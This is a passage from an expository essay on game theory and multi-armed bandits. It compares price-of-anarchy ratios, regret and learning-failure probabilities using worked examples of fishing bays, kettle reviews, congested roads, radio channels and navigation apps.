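The first part is the loss from not knowing, which even a planner can't avoid, and the second is the price of anarchy. With $\gamma=0.95$ they are 1.04 and 1.09. With $\gamma=0.8$ the whole 1.13 comes from not knowing, so a critic who used the clairvoyant benchmark would blame the visitors' selfishness for a loss that no coordination could have prevented.

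Even the best possible plan can end in a learning failure. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a single seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller keeps all the future profit and so has no reason to leave the experiments to someone else. Yet Rothschild showed that a seller who discounts future profit, chooses from a finite set of prices and plans perfectly may never learn what demand is like. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) traces this to the opportunity cost of experimenting, which is the profit given up by testing a doubtful price instead of charging one that looks better.

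In the village, one trip resolves all uncertainty, so a patient planner makes no lasting mistake. When results are noisy, even a very patient planner can make one. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) describes it as well known that, if the options are unrelated and the future is discounted at all, someone who chooses optimally always has some chance of settling on a worse option. Settling on a worse option counts as a learning failure, even though the person's choices are by definition perfect when compared with the planner's.

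The planner benchmark therefore isolates the cost of self-interest, but it is hard to calculate because it requires finding the best plan first. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves but not which, and even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. They use the clairvoyant as their benchmark instead. In one of their examples, a price of $p$ finds a buyer with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under the first curve and $0.8-0.3p$ under the second. At a price of 1 both probabilities are one half, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell which curve applies.

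Suppose the seller considers only the next sale and gives the second curve a probability of 2/3. The expected revenue is then $p-0.5p^2$, which is highest at $p=1$. The seller charges 1, learns nothing and so charges 1 for ever. A seller who knew the true curve would charge 0.78 or 1.33, depending on the curve, and earn about 0.54 per customer on average instead of 0.50. The ratio of these revenues is only 1.07, even though the first seller is certain never to learn which curve is true.

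The choice of benchmark matters less as the number of visitors grows, if they all count equally. If the village expects 1,000 visitors and gives every day the same weight, the planner averages just under 0.68 kilos a day, and the ratio to the selfish catch is 1.13 with either benchmark. A one-time loss from testing hardly affects an average over a thousand days. The benchmarks differ most when the future is short or heavily discounted.

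### From regret to a ratio

Collective regret already compares a group with the clairvoyant, so it converts directly into a ratio. The best possible reward for $T$ agents is $\mu^{*}T$, and the group gets that amount less its regret. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\mu^{*}T}{\mu^{*}T-\text{Regret}(T)}=\frac{1}{1-\dfrac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\mu^{*}T}} .$$

As long as $\mu^{*}$ is positive, the ratio is 1 when the regret per agent is zero and rises as that regret grows. So the ratio tends to 1 exactly when the regret per agent tends to zero, which does not happen if the group's regret grows in proportion to its size.

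One kettle pleases 60 percent of its buyers and the other 50 percent, and each starts with one review. The chance of an unlucky start, with a bad review for the better kettle and a good one for the worse, lowers the average by 0.02 pleased buyers per customer. Over 10,000 customers that is a loss of 200 out of a possible 6,000, so the ratio is 6,000/5,800, or about 1.03. Counting the tied starts, which can also end badly, raises the loss to about 350 and the ratio to 1.06.

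Harrison and colleagues use a unit that lies between regret and the ratio. They divide the lost revenue by what the clairvoyant earns per customer, which converts the loss into an equivalent number of the clairvoyant's customers. For the kettles, losing 200 buyers at 0.6 each is equivalent to losing 333 of the clairvoyant's 10,000 customers, and 10,000/(10,000 − 333) is again 1.03.

As the number of customers grows, the ratio falls toward 1 for a group that learns, but a greedy group's ratio stays at about 1.06 whether it has ten thousand customers or ten million. Leaving out constant factors, a good bandit algorithm loses about 92 pleased buyers in the first 10,000 customers, a ratio of 1.016, and 138 in the first million, a ratio of 1.0002.

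### Adding 1 to every reward

Now suppose every customer also gets a free gift worth as much as being pleased with the kettle, so each reward rises by 1. Customers still compare the two kettles the same way, so they buy the same ones and get stuck as often as before. The loss from the unlucky start is still 200, but the best possible total is now 16,000, so the ratio falls from 1.03 to 16,000/15,800, or about 1.01.

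Subtracting a constant raises the ratio. If every customer needs a kettle and pays a price worth half a pleased purchase, the best total falls to 1,000 and the ratio rises to 1.25. If the price is worth 0.58 of a pleased purchase, the best total is 200, the group's average total is zero, and the ratio is infinite. Behaviour and regret are the same in all these cases.

Piliouras and colleagues make this one of their main criticisms of the price of anarchy, for costs as well as rewards. Adding a fixed amount to every cost raises the measured cost of the optimum and brings the ratio closer to 1. If the costs are exact measurements, the ratio at least describes something real, but if only the differences between a player's options matter, the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of zero and a bound on it has no behavioural meaning.

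The first reading suits roads better than kettles. Zero minutes is a natural starting point for travel time, so the 3 to 4 ratio between trips of 45 and 60 minutes is meaningful. It is much less clear what zero satisfaction with a kettle would be.

Even when cost is measured in minutes, though, the ratio depends on where the trip is taken to begin. In an example from Shilov and colleagues, all drivers first travel along an access road and then choose between two roads. The access road takes the same time whichever they choose, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the two roads are Pigou's and the access road takes an hour, the average trip takes 2 hours instead of a possible 1.75, and the ratio is 1.14 rather than the 4/3 it would be without the access road. With a three-hour access road it is 1.07. Shilov and colleagues argue that the inefficiency of the two roads should not depend on where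 drivers started.

They propose counting savings instead of costs. Each traveller has a reference cost, such as the longest trip they would still make, and savings are measured against it. The ratio divides the average saving under the best split of traffic by the average saving at equilibrium. With a reference of 2 hours on Pigou's roads, drivers save 1 hour each at equilibrium and an average of 1.25 hours under the best split, so the ratio is 1.25. Adding an hour-long access road leaves the ratio unchanged if the reference also rises by an hour. But a reference of 90 minutes gives savings of 0.5 and 0.75 hours, and a ratio of 1.5. The ratio therefore no longer depends on where the trip starts, but it does depend on how long a trip must be before people would rather stay at home, which is harder to measure.

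Multiplying one player's rewards can also change the ratio. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give a two-player game where the ratio rises from 3/2 to 13/8 when they multiply the first player's rewards by 3. Their numbers fit a game between two partners who get 3 each if both work hard and 2 each if both shirk. If only one shirks, that partner gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both shirk at equilibrium. Before the change, the best total is 3 + 3 = 6 and the equilibrium total is 2 + 2 = 4. Afterwards, the equilibrium total is 6 + 2 = 8, and the best total is 12 + 1 = 13, with the first partner shirking and the second working. Changing the unit of one player's rewards has therefore changed which outcome a planner would recommend. When people's units are not comparable, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani prefer to use the product of the two rewards.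 The best product is 9/4 of the equilibrium product both before and after the change.

Unlike the ordinary ratio, regret stays the same when a constant is added to every reward. It doubles when every reward doubles, while the ratio does not change. The probability of a learning failure is the same in both cases, because it depends only on which option people choose and which one is better. It is the only one of these measures that needs no common scale, which is also why it does not show how much reward people lose when a failure happens.

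Whether the ratio tends to 1 is less easily changed than its value. If the regret per customer tends to 0, the ratio tends to 1 with or without the free gift. *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016) gives a similar result for parallel roads on which delay rises steadily and without limit. If the price of anarchy of such a network tends to 1 as traffic grows, it still does when a fixed delay is added to each road, even if the added delay differs from road to road.

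### A loss with nothing left to learn

Pigou's drivers know both delays exactly, so the probability of a learning failure is zero. Yet they spend a third more time on the road than necessary. Since no information is missing, the planner and the clairvoyant recommend the same split, so either can serve as the benchmark.

The formula for collective regret doesn't measure this loss either. It compares the group with everyone always using the best arm. If everyone uses one road, the trip takes an hour whichever road it is, so the drivers have no regret by this measure. They would do better with half of them on each road, but the formula doesn't compare them with a group that splits up. The formula assumes that an option stays as good however many people choose it. This is true of kettles, so the best plan there is for everyone to buy the same one, and the formula works.

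### What the ratio leaves out

Two websites each sell 10,000 customers one of two kettles, a better one that pleases 60 percent of its buyers and a worse one that pleases 50 percent. On the first website, there is a one in five chance that everyone buys the worse kettle; otherwise everyone buys the better one. The second tests too cautiously and sends 2,000 customers to the worse kettle before it switches for good. On average, both have 200 fewer pleased buyers than if everyone had bought the better kettle, and both have a ratio of 1.03.

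A single ratio does not show whether a loss is still growing or has stopped. After 100,000 customers, the first site has lost 2,000 on average and its ratio is still 1.03, while the second has still lost only 200 and its ratio has fallen to 1.003. In the fishing village, the planner's 9 percent advantage also does not show how gains and losses are spread across visitors. The first visitor expects to catch 0.4 kilos less than a selfish one, and each later visitor expects to catch 0.08 kilos more, so it takes five later visitors to make up for the first.

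The average also doesn't show how the loss is spread across groups. On the second site, every run of 10,000 customers loses the same 200. On the first site, four runs in five lose nothing and the fifth loses 1,000, a ratio of 1.2. A company that runs a hundred such sites might care only about the average, but customers at an unlucky site don't benefit from better results at the others.

The ratio doesn't identify the cause of the loss either. A third site might tell everyone which kettle is better and still lose the equivalent of 200 pleased buyers, because too many people order it at once and wait too long for delivery. The first site needs more reviews of the neglected kettle, the second should stop testing sooner, and the third has to steer some buyers away from the popular kettle, since more reviews wouldn't shorten its queue.

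### What the probability of failure leaves out

A change in the prize shows how far the chance of a failure can be from its cost. In each row of this table, a visitor expects less from the untried bay than the 0.6 kilos of the known one, so selfish visitors never try it:

| Untried bay, if it is good | Chance that it is good | Chance of a learning failure | Ratio to planner, $\gamma=0.95$ | Ratio to clairvoyant |
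|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 kilos a day | 90% | 90% | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 kilo a day | 20% | 20% | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 kilos a day | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.78 | 1.83 |

The order is exactly reversed. The village that almost certainly misses the better bay loses next to nothing, and the village that misses it one time in two hundred loses the most. The same happens with kettles. If two kettles please 60 and 59 percent of buyers, the unlucky start has a probability of 23.6 percent, and the average loss is 24 pleased buyers in 10,000. If they please 90 and 10 percent, the probability falls to 1 percent, but the average loss rises to 80.

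The failure probability also leaves out what is lost by avoiding a failure. With $\gamma=0.8$, a village that always tests the second bay never misses a better one, but it catches 0.584 kilos a day instead of 0.6. Exploration can also harm others more than it benefits the explorer. Loginova and Taylor restate Rothschild's problem with two buyers who come one after the other. Each values the good at either 1 or some lower amount, and the seller does not know the share of buyers with the high value. Suppose the lower amount is 0.52 and that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller who charges both buyers 0.52 always sells, earns 1.04 and learns nothing. A seller who charges 1 first learns from the first buyer's answer, sets the second price accordingly and earns 1.09 on average. But some buyers now go without, and the total value of the goods to those who get them falls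 from 1.52 to 1.17.

The definition of learning failure leaves out some losses. If half the customers go on buying the worse kettle for ever, perhaps because they never read reviews, there is no learning failure, because the other half choose the better one. But the group still loses 500 pleased buyers in every 10,000, which is more than the greedy customers lose on average. Banihashem and colleagues also distinguish a weaker form of failure, *incomplete learning*, in which there is some chance that an endless line of agents chooses the best option only a finite number of times. Under either definition, a group that takes a million customers to find the better kettle and then stays with it has learned.

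The probability of failure also doesn't measure the direct effects agents have on each other. Suppose the better kettle is so noisy that each purchase harms the neighbours by the equivalent of 0.2 pleased buyers. No customer takes this into account, so the purchases and the chance of failure are the same as before. But if all 10,000 customers buy the better kettle, the total is now 6,000 − 2,000 = 4,000. A group stuck on the quiet one gets 5,000, so the "failure" is the better outcome. Piliouras and colleagues describe the general case, in which a player's costs include a term that depends only on other players' choices. The term doesn't change that player's incentives, but it can change the social cost by any amount and can change which outcome is best.

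### Worst cases and every case

The 4/3 for roads with affine delays is the worst ratio in a whole class of games, whereas the 1.09 belongs to one village. To compare like with like, take every village that has one known bay and one untried bay whose yield shows in a single trip. If the known bay yields $s$, and the untried one yields $X$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, a planner who tries it does better than the selfish visitors by a factor of

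$$\frac{pX}{s}+\gamma\,(1-p) .$$

Visitors avoid the untried bay only if $pX$ is at most $s$, so the ratio stays below $1+\gamma$, or 1.95 with $\gamma=0.95$. Bays with a small chance of a large payoff, such as the one in the last row of the table, come close to this limit.

The limit is much higher with more untried options. According to *Incentivizing exploration* (2014), selfish agents in discounted bandit problems with unrelated arms are guaranteed only a share $1-\gamma$ of the reward a planner would get. The worst ratio of the planner's reward to theirs is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for $\gamma=0.95$ and 5 for $\gamma=0.8$.

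One half of this result has a short proof. Let $x$ be the expected reward of the option that looks best at the start. On average, the best-looking option does not look worse as evidence comes in, so selfish agents expect at least $x$ in every round and at least $x/(1-\gamma)$ in total. *Incentivizing exploration* bounds how much the optimal total can shrink when the discount factor falls. At a discount factor of zero, only the first round counts and the optimal total is $x$, so the bound implies that the planner's total at discount factor $\gamma$ is at most $x/(1-\gamma)^2$. The planner's total is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the selfish agents' total.

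Han and colleagues describe the "Diamonds in the Rough" problems, which reach this limit. Suppose the known bay yields 1 kilo a day and there are endlessly many untried bays. Each untried bay has a one in a thousand chance of yielding 990 kilos a day and is otherwise empty. A visitor expects 0.99 kilos from an untried bay, so stays with the known one. A planner with $\gamma=0.95$ tries new bays until it finds a good one, and its expected discounted total is about 19.4 times what visitors get by staying.

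This huge ratio comes from rare successes. If discounting stands for the chance that the fishing ends, the planner's village has only a 2 percent chance of finding a good bay in time. In the other 98 percent of cases, its visitors catch nothing, while the selfish village would have caught its kilo a day. Someone who saw one village of each kind would almost always conclude that selfishness works better.

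The same work shows how much money can improve the guarantee. If a site can spend a share $b$ of the planner's reward on payments, it can guarantee a share $\rho$ of that reward as long as

$$\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{1-\rho}>\sqrt{\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, payments worth a little over 7 percent of the planner's reward guarantee half of that reward, while 5 percent is guaranteed without payments. In the original village, the planner would need to pay only the first visitor to the untried bay, and 0.4 kilos' worth would make up for the bay's poorer prospects. Han and colleagues extend the analysis to people who value money differently, such as a professional photographer who is less willing than an amateur to accept a doubtful camera for a discount.

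A bound on the price of anarchy limits the loss from above, while a theorem about learning failure limits it from below. The ratio is at most 4/3 in networks with affine delays, and many of them stay far below that. The main theorem of Banihashem and colleagues shows that a greedy group's chance of failure does not fall to zero as the line gets longer. For any given pair of unrelated kettles of different quality, neither of them perfect or useless, the group's ratio therefore stays at least a fixed distance above 1. In Pigou's example, by contrast, the loss disappears entirely when there is little traffic.

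A ceiling on the loss helps someone decide whether a system can run without a coordinator, because it holds even if they know nothing else about the system. Someone who wants to know whether the problem will go away by itself needs a floor. Neither is a forecast, and the floor can be very low. In the example where customers share correct beliefs about the two kettles, the guaranteed loss was only two pleased customers in every 100,000, a ratio of 1.00003.

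## Games in which agents both crowd each other and learn

In most of the examples so far, agents either get in each other's way, like Pigou's drivers, or have something to learn, like the kettle customers. Drivers who use a navigation app are in both situations, because each adds to the traffic on a road and also reports what the road is like. The same goes for radio devices looking for a clear channel and video makers looking for a topic that people want to watch.

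Researchers have calculated prices of anarchy for such games, but the ratios do not all include the same losses. Some researchers assume that the agents already know how good each option is, so their ratios measure only the losses from crowding. Others follow the agents while they learn, so their ratios also include the losses from wrong beliefs.

### A second fishing boat

Suppose the fishing village gets a second boat, so that two new visitors go out every day. In this version, the known bay yields 1 kilo of fish a day, and the untried bay yields either 3 kilos every day or nothing. Two boats in the same bay split its catch. The second visitor can see where the first went, and everybody hears what earlier visitors caught.

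The total catch is always highest with one boat in each bay, because a second boat in a bay adds nothing. That total is 4 kilos if the untried bay is good and 1 kilo if it is empty. If the untried bay has a 10 percent chance of being good, the average is 1.3 kilos a day.

Now suppose selfish visitors know what the untried bay is like. If it is good, both fish there, because half of 3 kilos is more than the 1 kilo in the other bay. Together they catch 3 kilos, instead of the 4 they would catch if they split up. If it is empty, both fish in the known bay and catch 1 kilo in total, which is the best possible. They catch 1.2 kilos a day on average, so crowding reduces the village's average catch by 0.1 kilos a day.

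If the visitors don't know, the second one expects 0.3 kilos from the untried bay and 0.5 from sharing the known one, so he shares. Nobody ever tries the untried bay, and the total stays at 1 kilo. The missing knowledge costs another 0.2 kilos a day. In general,

$$W^{*}-W_{\text{unknown}}=\underbrace{(W^{*}-W_{\text{known}})}_{\text{crowding part}}+\underbrace{(W_{\text{known}}-W_{\text{unknown}})}_{\text{learning part}},$$

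where $W^{*}$ is the best possible total and the other two are the totals of selfish agents who do and do not know the rewards. The ratio splits in the same way. The village's total ratio is 1.3, which is a price of anarchy of 1.08 with known rewards, multiplied by 1.2 for the missing knowledge.

### Crowding as a reason to explore

If the untried bay has a 25 percent chance of being good, the second visitor expects 0.75 kilos there. That is more than the half kilo he would get by sharing the known bay, so he goes. He only wants to avoid sharing and has no interest in the information, but by evening everybody knows what the bay is like.

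| Chance that the untried bay is good | Best possible | Selfish, bay known | Selfish, bay unknown | Crowding part | Learning part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 25%, first day | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 25%, later days | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a single boat, every visitor would stay in the known bay, as before, and the village would catch 1 kilo a day instead of a possible 1.5, losing 0.5 kilos because nobody explores. A village with two boats whose visitors know both bays loses 0.25 kilos a day because they crowd. A village with both problems also loses 0.25 kilos a day after the first day, rather than the combined 0.75, because crowding has led visitors to explore.

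On the first day, the learning part is negative. The visitors' ignorance spreads them across the bays, which is the best arrangement, and the average falls once they know enough to go to the same bay. If the village kept all catches secret, the second visitor would go to the untried bay every day and the average would stay at 1.75 kilos. Secrecy would not help when the chance is 10 percent, because nobody tries the untried bay anyway.

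More boats would help in that case. With four boats, the last visitor to set out would get only a quarter of a kilo in the known bay, so he would try the other bay, where his expected catch is 0.3 kilos. If that bay turned out to be good, three boats would fish there from then on and one would stay behind. The total catch would be the best possible every day, although four people would share it.

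Crowding also reduces what the group gives up by exploring. In the village with one boat, a planner who wants to test the untried bay gives up most of a day's expected catch. With two boats, the group gives up nothing, since one boat can catch everything in the known bay while the other tests the untried one. Only the visitor who goes to the untried bay loses, by 0.2 kilos on average.

The effect can reverse when the same people return every day. Long-lived agents already tend to free-ride on each other's searching, and having to share a good bay soon after finding it further weakens the incentive to look for one. *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* cites a result by Brânzei and Peres that competing players explore less in the long run than cooperating ones.

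### Ratios with known rewards

In *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study players who, on average, split an arm's reward equally when they choose the same arm. Their example is a video platform where creators who choose the same topic share its audience. They calculate the price of anarchy for players who know the rewards of every arm.

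In one of their examples, three players choose among arms that pay 1, 0.4 and 0.2. At equilibrium two players share the first arm and get 0.5 each, and the third player takes the second arm. The total is 1.4, whereas one player on each arm would make 1.6. With $N$ players and $K$ arms, the ratio is at most

$$\frac{N+\min(K,N)-1}{N}.$$

An unused arm must yield less than the average player gets, or somebody would switch to it. The planner would add at most $\min(K,N)-1$ such arms, each adding less than $1/N$ of the equilibrium total, so the ratio of the planner's total to the equilibrium total is below $1+(\min(K,N)-1)/N$. The ratio comes close to this limit when one arm yields 1 and all the others yield slightly less than $1/N$, so every player chooses the first. The limit is 1.5 for two players and two arms, and it stays below 2 for any number of players.

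The bound assumes that each player settles on a definite arm. If three players face arms that pay 1, 0.6 and 0.48, they can settle on arms that give them a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2.08, a ratio of 1.3. But in another equilibrium, all three pick at random with the same probabilities. They then sometimes collide by accident, which lowers the average total to about 1.38 and raises the ratio to 1.5.

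Xu and colleagues measure the loss from learning separately. Their method lets each player learn the rewards and move towards the equilibrium without communicating with the others. They define a player's regret by comparing each round with the best arm given the other players' choices. Both this regret and the number of rounds spent out of equilibrium grow only logarithmically with the total number of rounds. The loss per round from learning therefore disappears in the long run, while the loss from crowding remains. In their example, players who have learned everything still earn 1.4 instead of 1.6.

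Crowding can do far more damage when it destroys the reward. In *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026), each device in a radio network is active only part of the time, and if two devices use the same channel at once, neither gets its message through. Even though all the devices know how good the channels are and how often each device is active, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

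Suppose ten devices, each active half the time, choose between a channel that always works and one that works about once in a million tries. Every device does better on the good channel, however crowded it is, so all ten choose it. A message then gets through only when exactly one device is active, which happens in about 1 percent of rounds. If a planner gave the good channel to a single device, a message would get through in half the rounds, so the price of anarchy is at least 51. The crowded outcome is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is just as high.

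The ratio is small when the channels are similar and uncrowded. If all channels are equally good and each device is active 1 percent of the time, the bound from Arroues-Paykin and colleagues is about 1.015 with 50 devices per channel and about 2.6 with 300. They also prove that finding the planner's best assignment is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in general when devices differ in how often they are active. A simple rule that places the busiest devices first reaches at least 61 percent of the optimum.

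### Ratios that include wrong beliefs

In *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, players do not know what the arms pay. If several choose the same arm, one of them at random gets its reward, so the average payoff is the same as in the model of Xu and colleagues. But the ratio compares the discounted rewards of the optimal and selfish groups while the players are still learning. If the best $N$ arms pay $\mu_1>\mu_2>\dots>\mu_N$ on average, the ratio can be as high as

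$$1+\frac{\mu_2+\dots+\mu_N}{\mu_1}.$$

In the worst case, every player initially believes that the first arm is more than $N$ times as good as any other. Each would rather have a $1/N$ share of that arm than the whole of another, so they all choose it. It gives a reward nearly every time, so nothing they see changes their minds, and they never test the other arms. If the other arms are in fact almost as good, the group gets a total reward of about 1 per round instead of $N$. The ratio is then close to 10 for ten players and grows without limit as the numbers of players and arms increase.

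With known rewards, the limit for ten players is 1.9. Here, players who knew the rewards would lose nothing, because each would take one of the ten good arms. The split used for the village therefore assigns the entire loss to the learning part, even though the loss takes the form of ten players colliding on one arm.

In this case, even a planner who shared the players' wrong beliefs would send them to different arms, because a second player on the same arm adds nothing to the total. This is also why the ratio is so large even though the worst case assumes that the players hardly care about the future. Patient players would test other arms. In simulations with ten players, the ratio was roughly 10 when players gave the next round 5 percent of the weight of the current one, and about 2 when they gave it 95 percent. The two simulations used different arms, so patience may not explain the whole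 difference.

Keeping results private also slows learning. Apart from logarithmic factors, selfish players need about $N$ times as long to rank the arms as a group that pools its results and never collides.

According to the same work, payments can fix the worst case but information cannot, because no recommendation or selective disclosure would move players who are so convinced that the first arm is better. In the fishing village with a 10 percent chance of a good bay, the proposed scheme would charge the visitor who keeps the known bay 0.5 kilos and pay the other 0.2 to try the untried bay. Both would then expect 0.5 kilos, as they did when they shared, and 0.3 kilos would be left over. Because players might lie about what they have seen, the scheme also heavily fines anyone who does not follow the recommendation. It brings the ratio down to 1.

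### Drivers who learn road conditions from each other

Hongbo Li and Lingjie Duan have studied navigation apps in three related models. In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024), the number of drivers who arrive varies from period to period. Each driver takes whichever road is quickest for him at the moment, choosing between a safe road and several risky roads whose condition changes between good and bad. Drivers on a risky road lengthen delays for those who come later, but they also make the app's information about the road more reliable, because the app combines their reports by majority vote.

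These drivers use a risky road more than a planner would want when they think it is probably in good condition, because they ignore the delays they leave behind. They use it too little when they think it is probably in bad condition, because they ignore how useful their reports would be to others. In one numerical example, drivers switch from overusing the road to underusing it when they put the probability of bad conditions at 30 percent.

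Drivers' beliefs about a road can stay wrong permanently. In one simulation, drivers initially believed that the risky road was in bad condition 66 percent of the time, when the true figure was 45 percent. This belief kept everyone off the road, so no reports came in and the belief never changed. Under the planner's routing, some drivers kept testing the road, and the belief moved to the true figure.

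*To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) has drivers arriving one at a time. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) covers commuters who return every day, remember what they saw and plan ahead. The worst-case ratios for the three models are as follows, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\lambda$ is the chance that a driver arrives in a given period and $N$ is the number of risky roads:

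| Drivers | App publishes all reports | App hides everything | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of varying size | can reach about 2 or more | no limit | below 5/4 |
| One at a time | at least $1/(1-\gamma^{1/\lambda})$ | no limit | at most 2 |
| Same commuters every day | no limit | no limit | $1+1/(4N+3)$ |

For single drivers who arrive in every period, the formula gives 20 when $\gamma=0.95$. This is also the worst ratio for selfish agents who choose among unrelated arms and do not crowd each other. The two ratios match because, in the case that Li and Duan use to prove the bound, a single driver adds almost nothing to the delay, and the whole ratio comes from missing exploration. The two roads look equally slow, so everyone stays on the safe one, whereas a planner accepts one slow trip on the risky road so that later drivers can benefit from what it reveals.

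The model with daily commuters allows a direct comparison of the two mistakes. There, the cost of a trip is the road's basic cost plus the share of commuters on it. Suppose the safe road has a basic cost of $c_0$ and the only risky road has an expected basic cost of $c$. As long as the two are not too far apart, the shares of commuters on the risky road are

$$\text{selfish: }\ \frac12+\frac{c_0-c}{2},\qquad\qquad \text{planner: }\ \frac12+\frac{c_0-c}{4}.$$

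So selfish commuters react twice as strongly to a difference between the roads as they should. With $c_0=2$ and $c=1.5$, three quarters of them take the risky road instead of five eighths, which raises the average cost by only 1.4 percent. The crowding mistake is small here, but the learning mistake can be much larger. If the risky road looks much worse than the safe one, the planner still sends a few commuters there every day, which barely raises the group's average cost. Selfish commuters may stop using it altogether. If the road then improves and stays good for years, they don't find out, so the ratio has no upper limit.

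### Which part information can fix

Hiding all information fails because drivers then know only how each road behaves on average. In one of Li and Duan's examples, a risky road usually clears quickly but is badly jammed today, while the safe road is empty. Drivers without current information all take the jammed road. In the village, secrecy worked because the bays never changed and the visitors' guesses happened to spread them out.

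The remedies therefore hide information only some of the time. When drivers arrive one at a time, the app always recommends the planner's road. It shows the current delays only if the driver would otherwise take a risky road when the planner prefers the safe one. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a driver in every period, this lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 20 to about 1.9. When drivers arrive in groups, the app tells a random subset nothing and gives the rest partly random recommendations. Li and Duan prove that no other method based on information alone can guarantee a lower ratio in that model.

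Daily commuters are harder to steer because each of them knows what yesterday's road was like. The app can influence their choice of a given road only if they did not take it yesterday. Suppose the only risky road has a basic cost of 0, the safe road has a basic cost of 1, and everybody took the risky road yesterday and found it good. They all take it again, at a cost of 1 each, because the safe road would cost 1 even if it were empty. A planner would move a quarter of them to the safe road, which would lower the average cost to 0.875. The ratio is 8/7, which is exactly the limit $1+1/(4N+3)$ for $N=1$. These commuters have nothing left to learn, so the remaining loss comes from crowding, and they would need a toll or a payment to change roads.

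### Following the ratio from day to day

Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, calculate a ratio for every day of the learning process. They divide the expected cost of what commuters do on that day by the optimal cost, and they call the result the price of learning. Monnot and Piliouras use the same name for a comparison between two kinds of equilibrium. The daily ratio splits like the village's:

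$$\frac{C(\text{day }t)}{C(\text{optimum})}=\frac{C(\text{day }t)}{C(\text{equilibrium})}\times\frac{C(\text{equilibrium})}{C(\text{optimum})}.$$

The last fraction is the price of anarchy, and the one before it measures how far the commuters are from equilibrium. Michailidis and colleagues simulate commuters who keep a running estimate of each route's cost, usually take the route with the lowest estimate and sometimes pick one at random. If the commuters never stop making random choices, the daily ratio may not settle at the price of anarchy.

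Being away from equilibrium can also lower the commuters' total cost. In the paper's version of Braess's network, the new link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the optimum stays at 300. If the total on some day is 360 because some commuters have not yet switched to the link, the ratio to the optimum is 1.2, which is 0.9 times the price of anarchy of 4/3. As on the village's first day, the group does better before everyone has learned which choice is best for them individually.

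They also model part of the Amsterdam metro before the North–South line opened in 2018, after it opened, and with a possible further connection. The equilibrium is optimal in all three cases, so any excess cost while commuters adapt is due to learning. Each expansion lowers the total cost at equilibrium, from 9,700 to 7,349 and then to 6,648, and narrows the gap in average cost between commuters from the west and the east of the city. In the simulations, however, commuters who learn faster take up the new routes first and gain more from them, so an expansion can shorten the average trip and still widen the gap until the others catch up.
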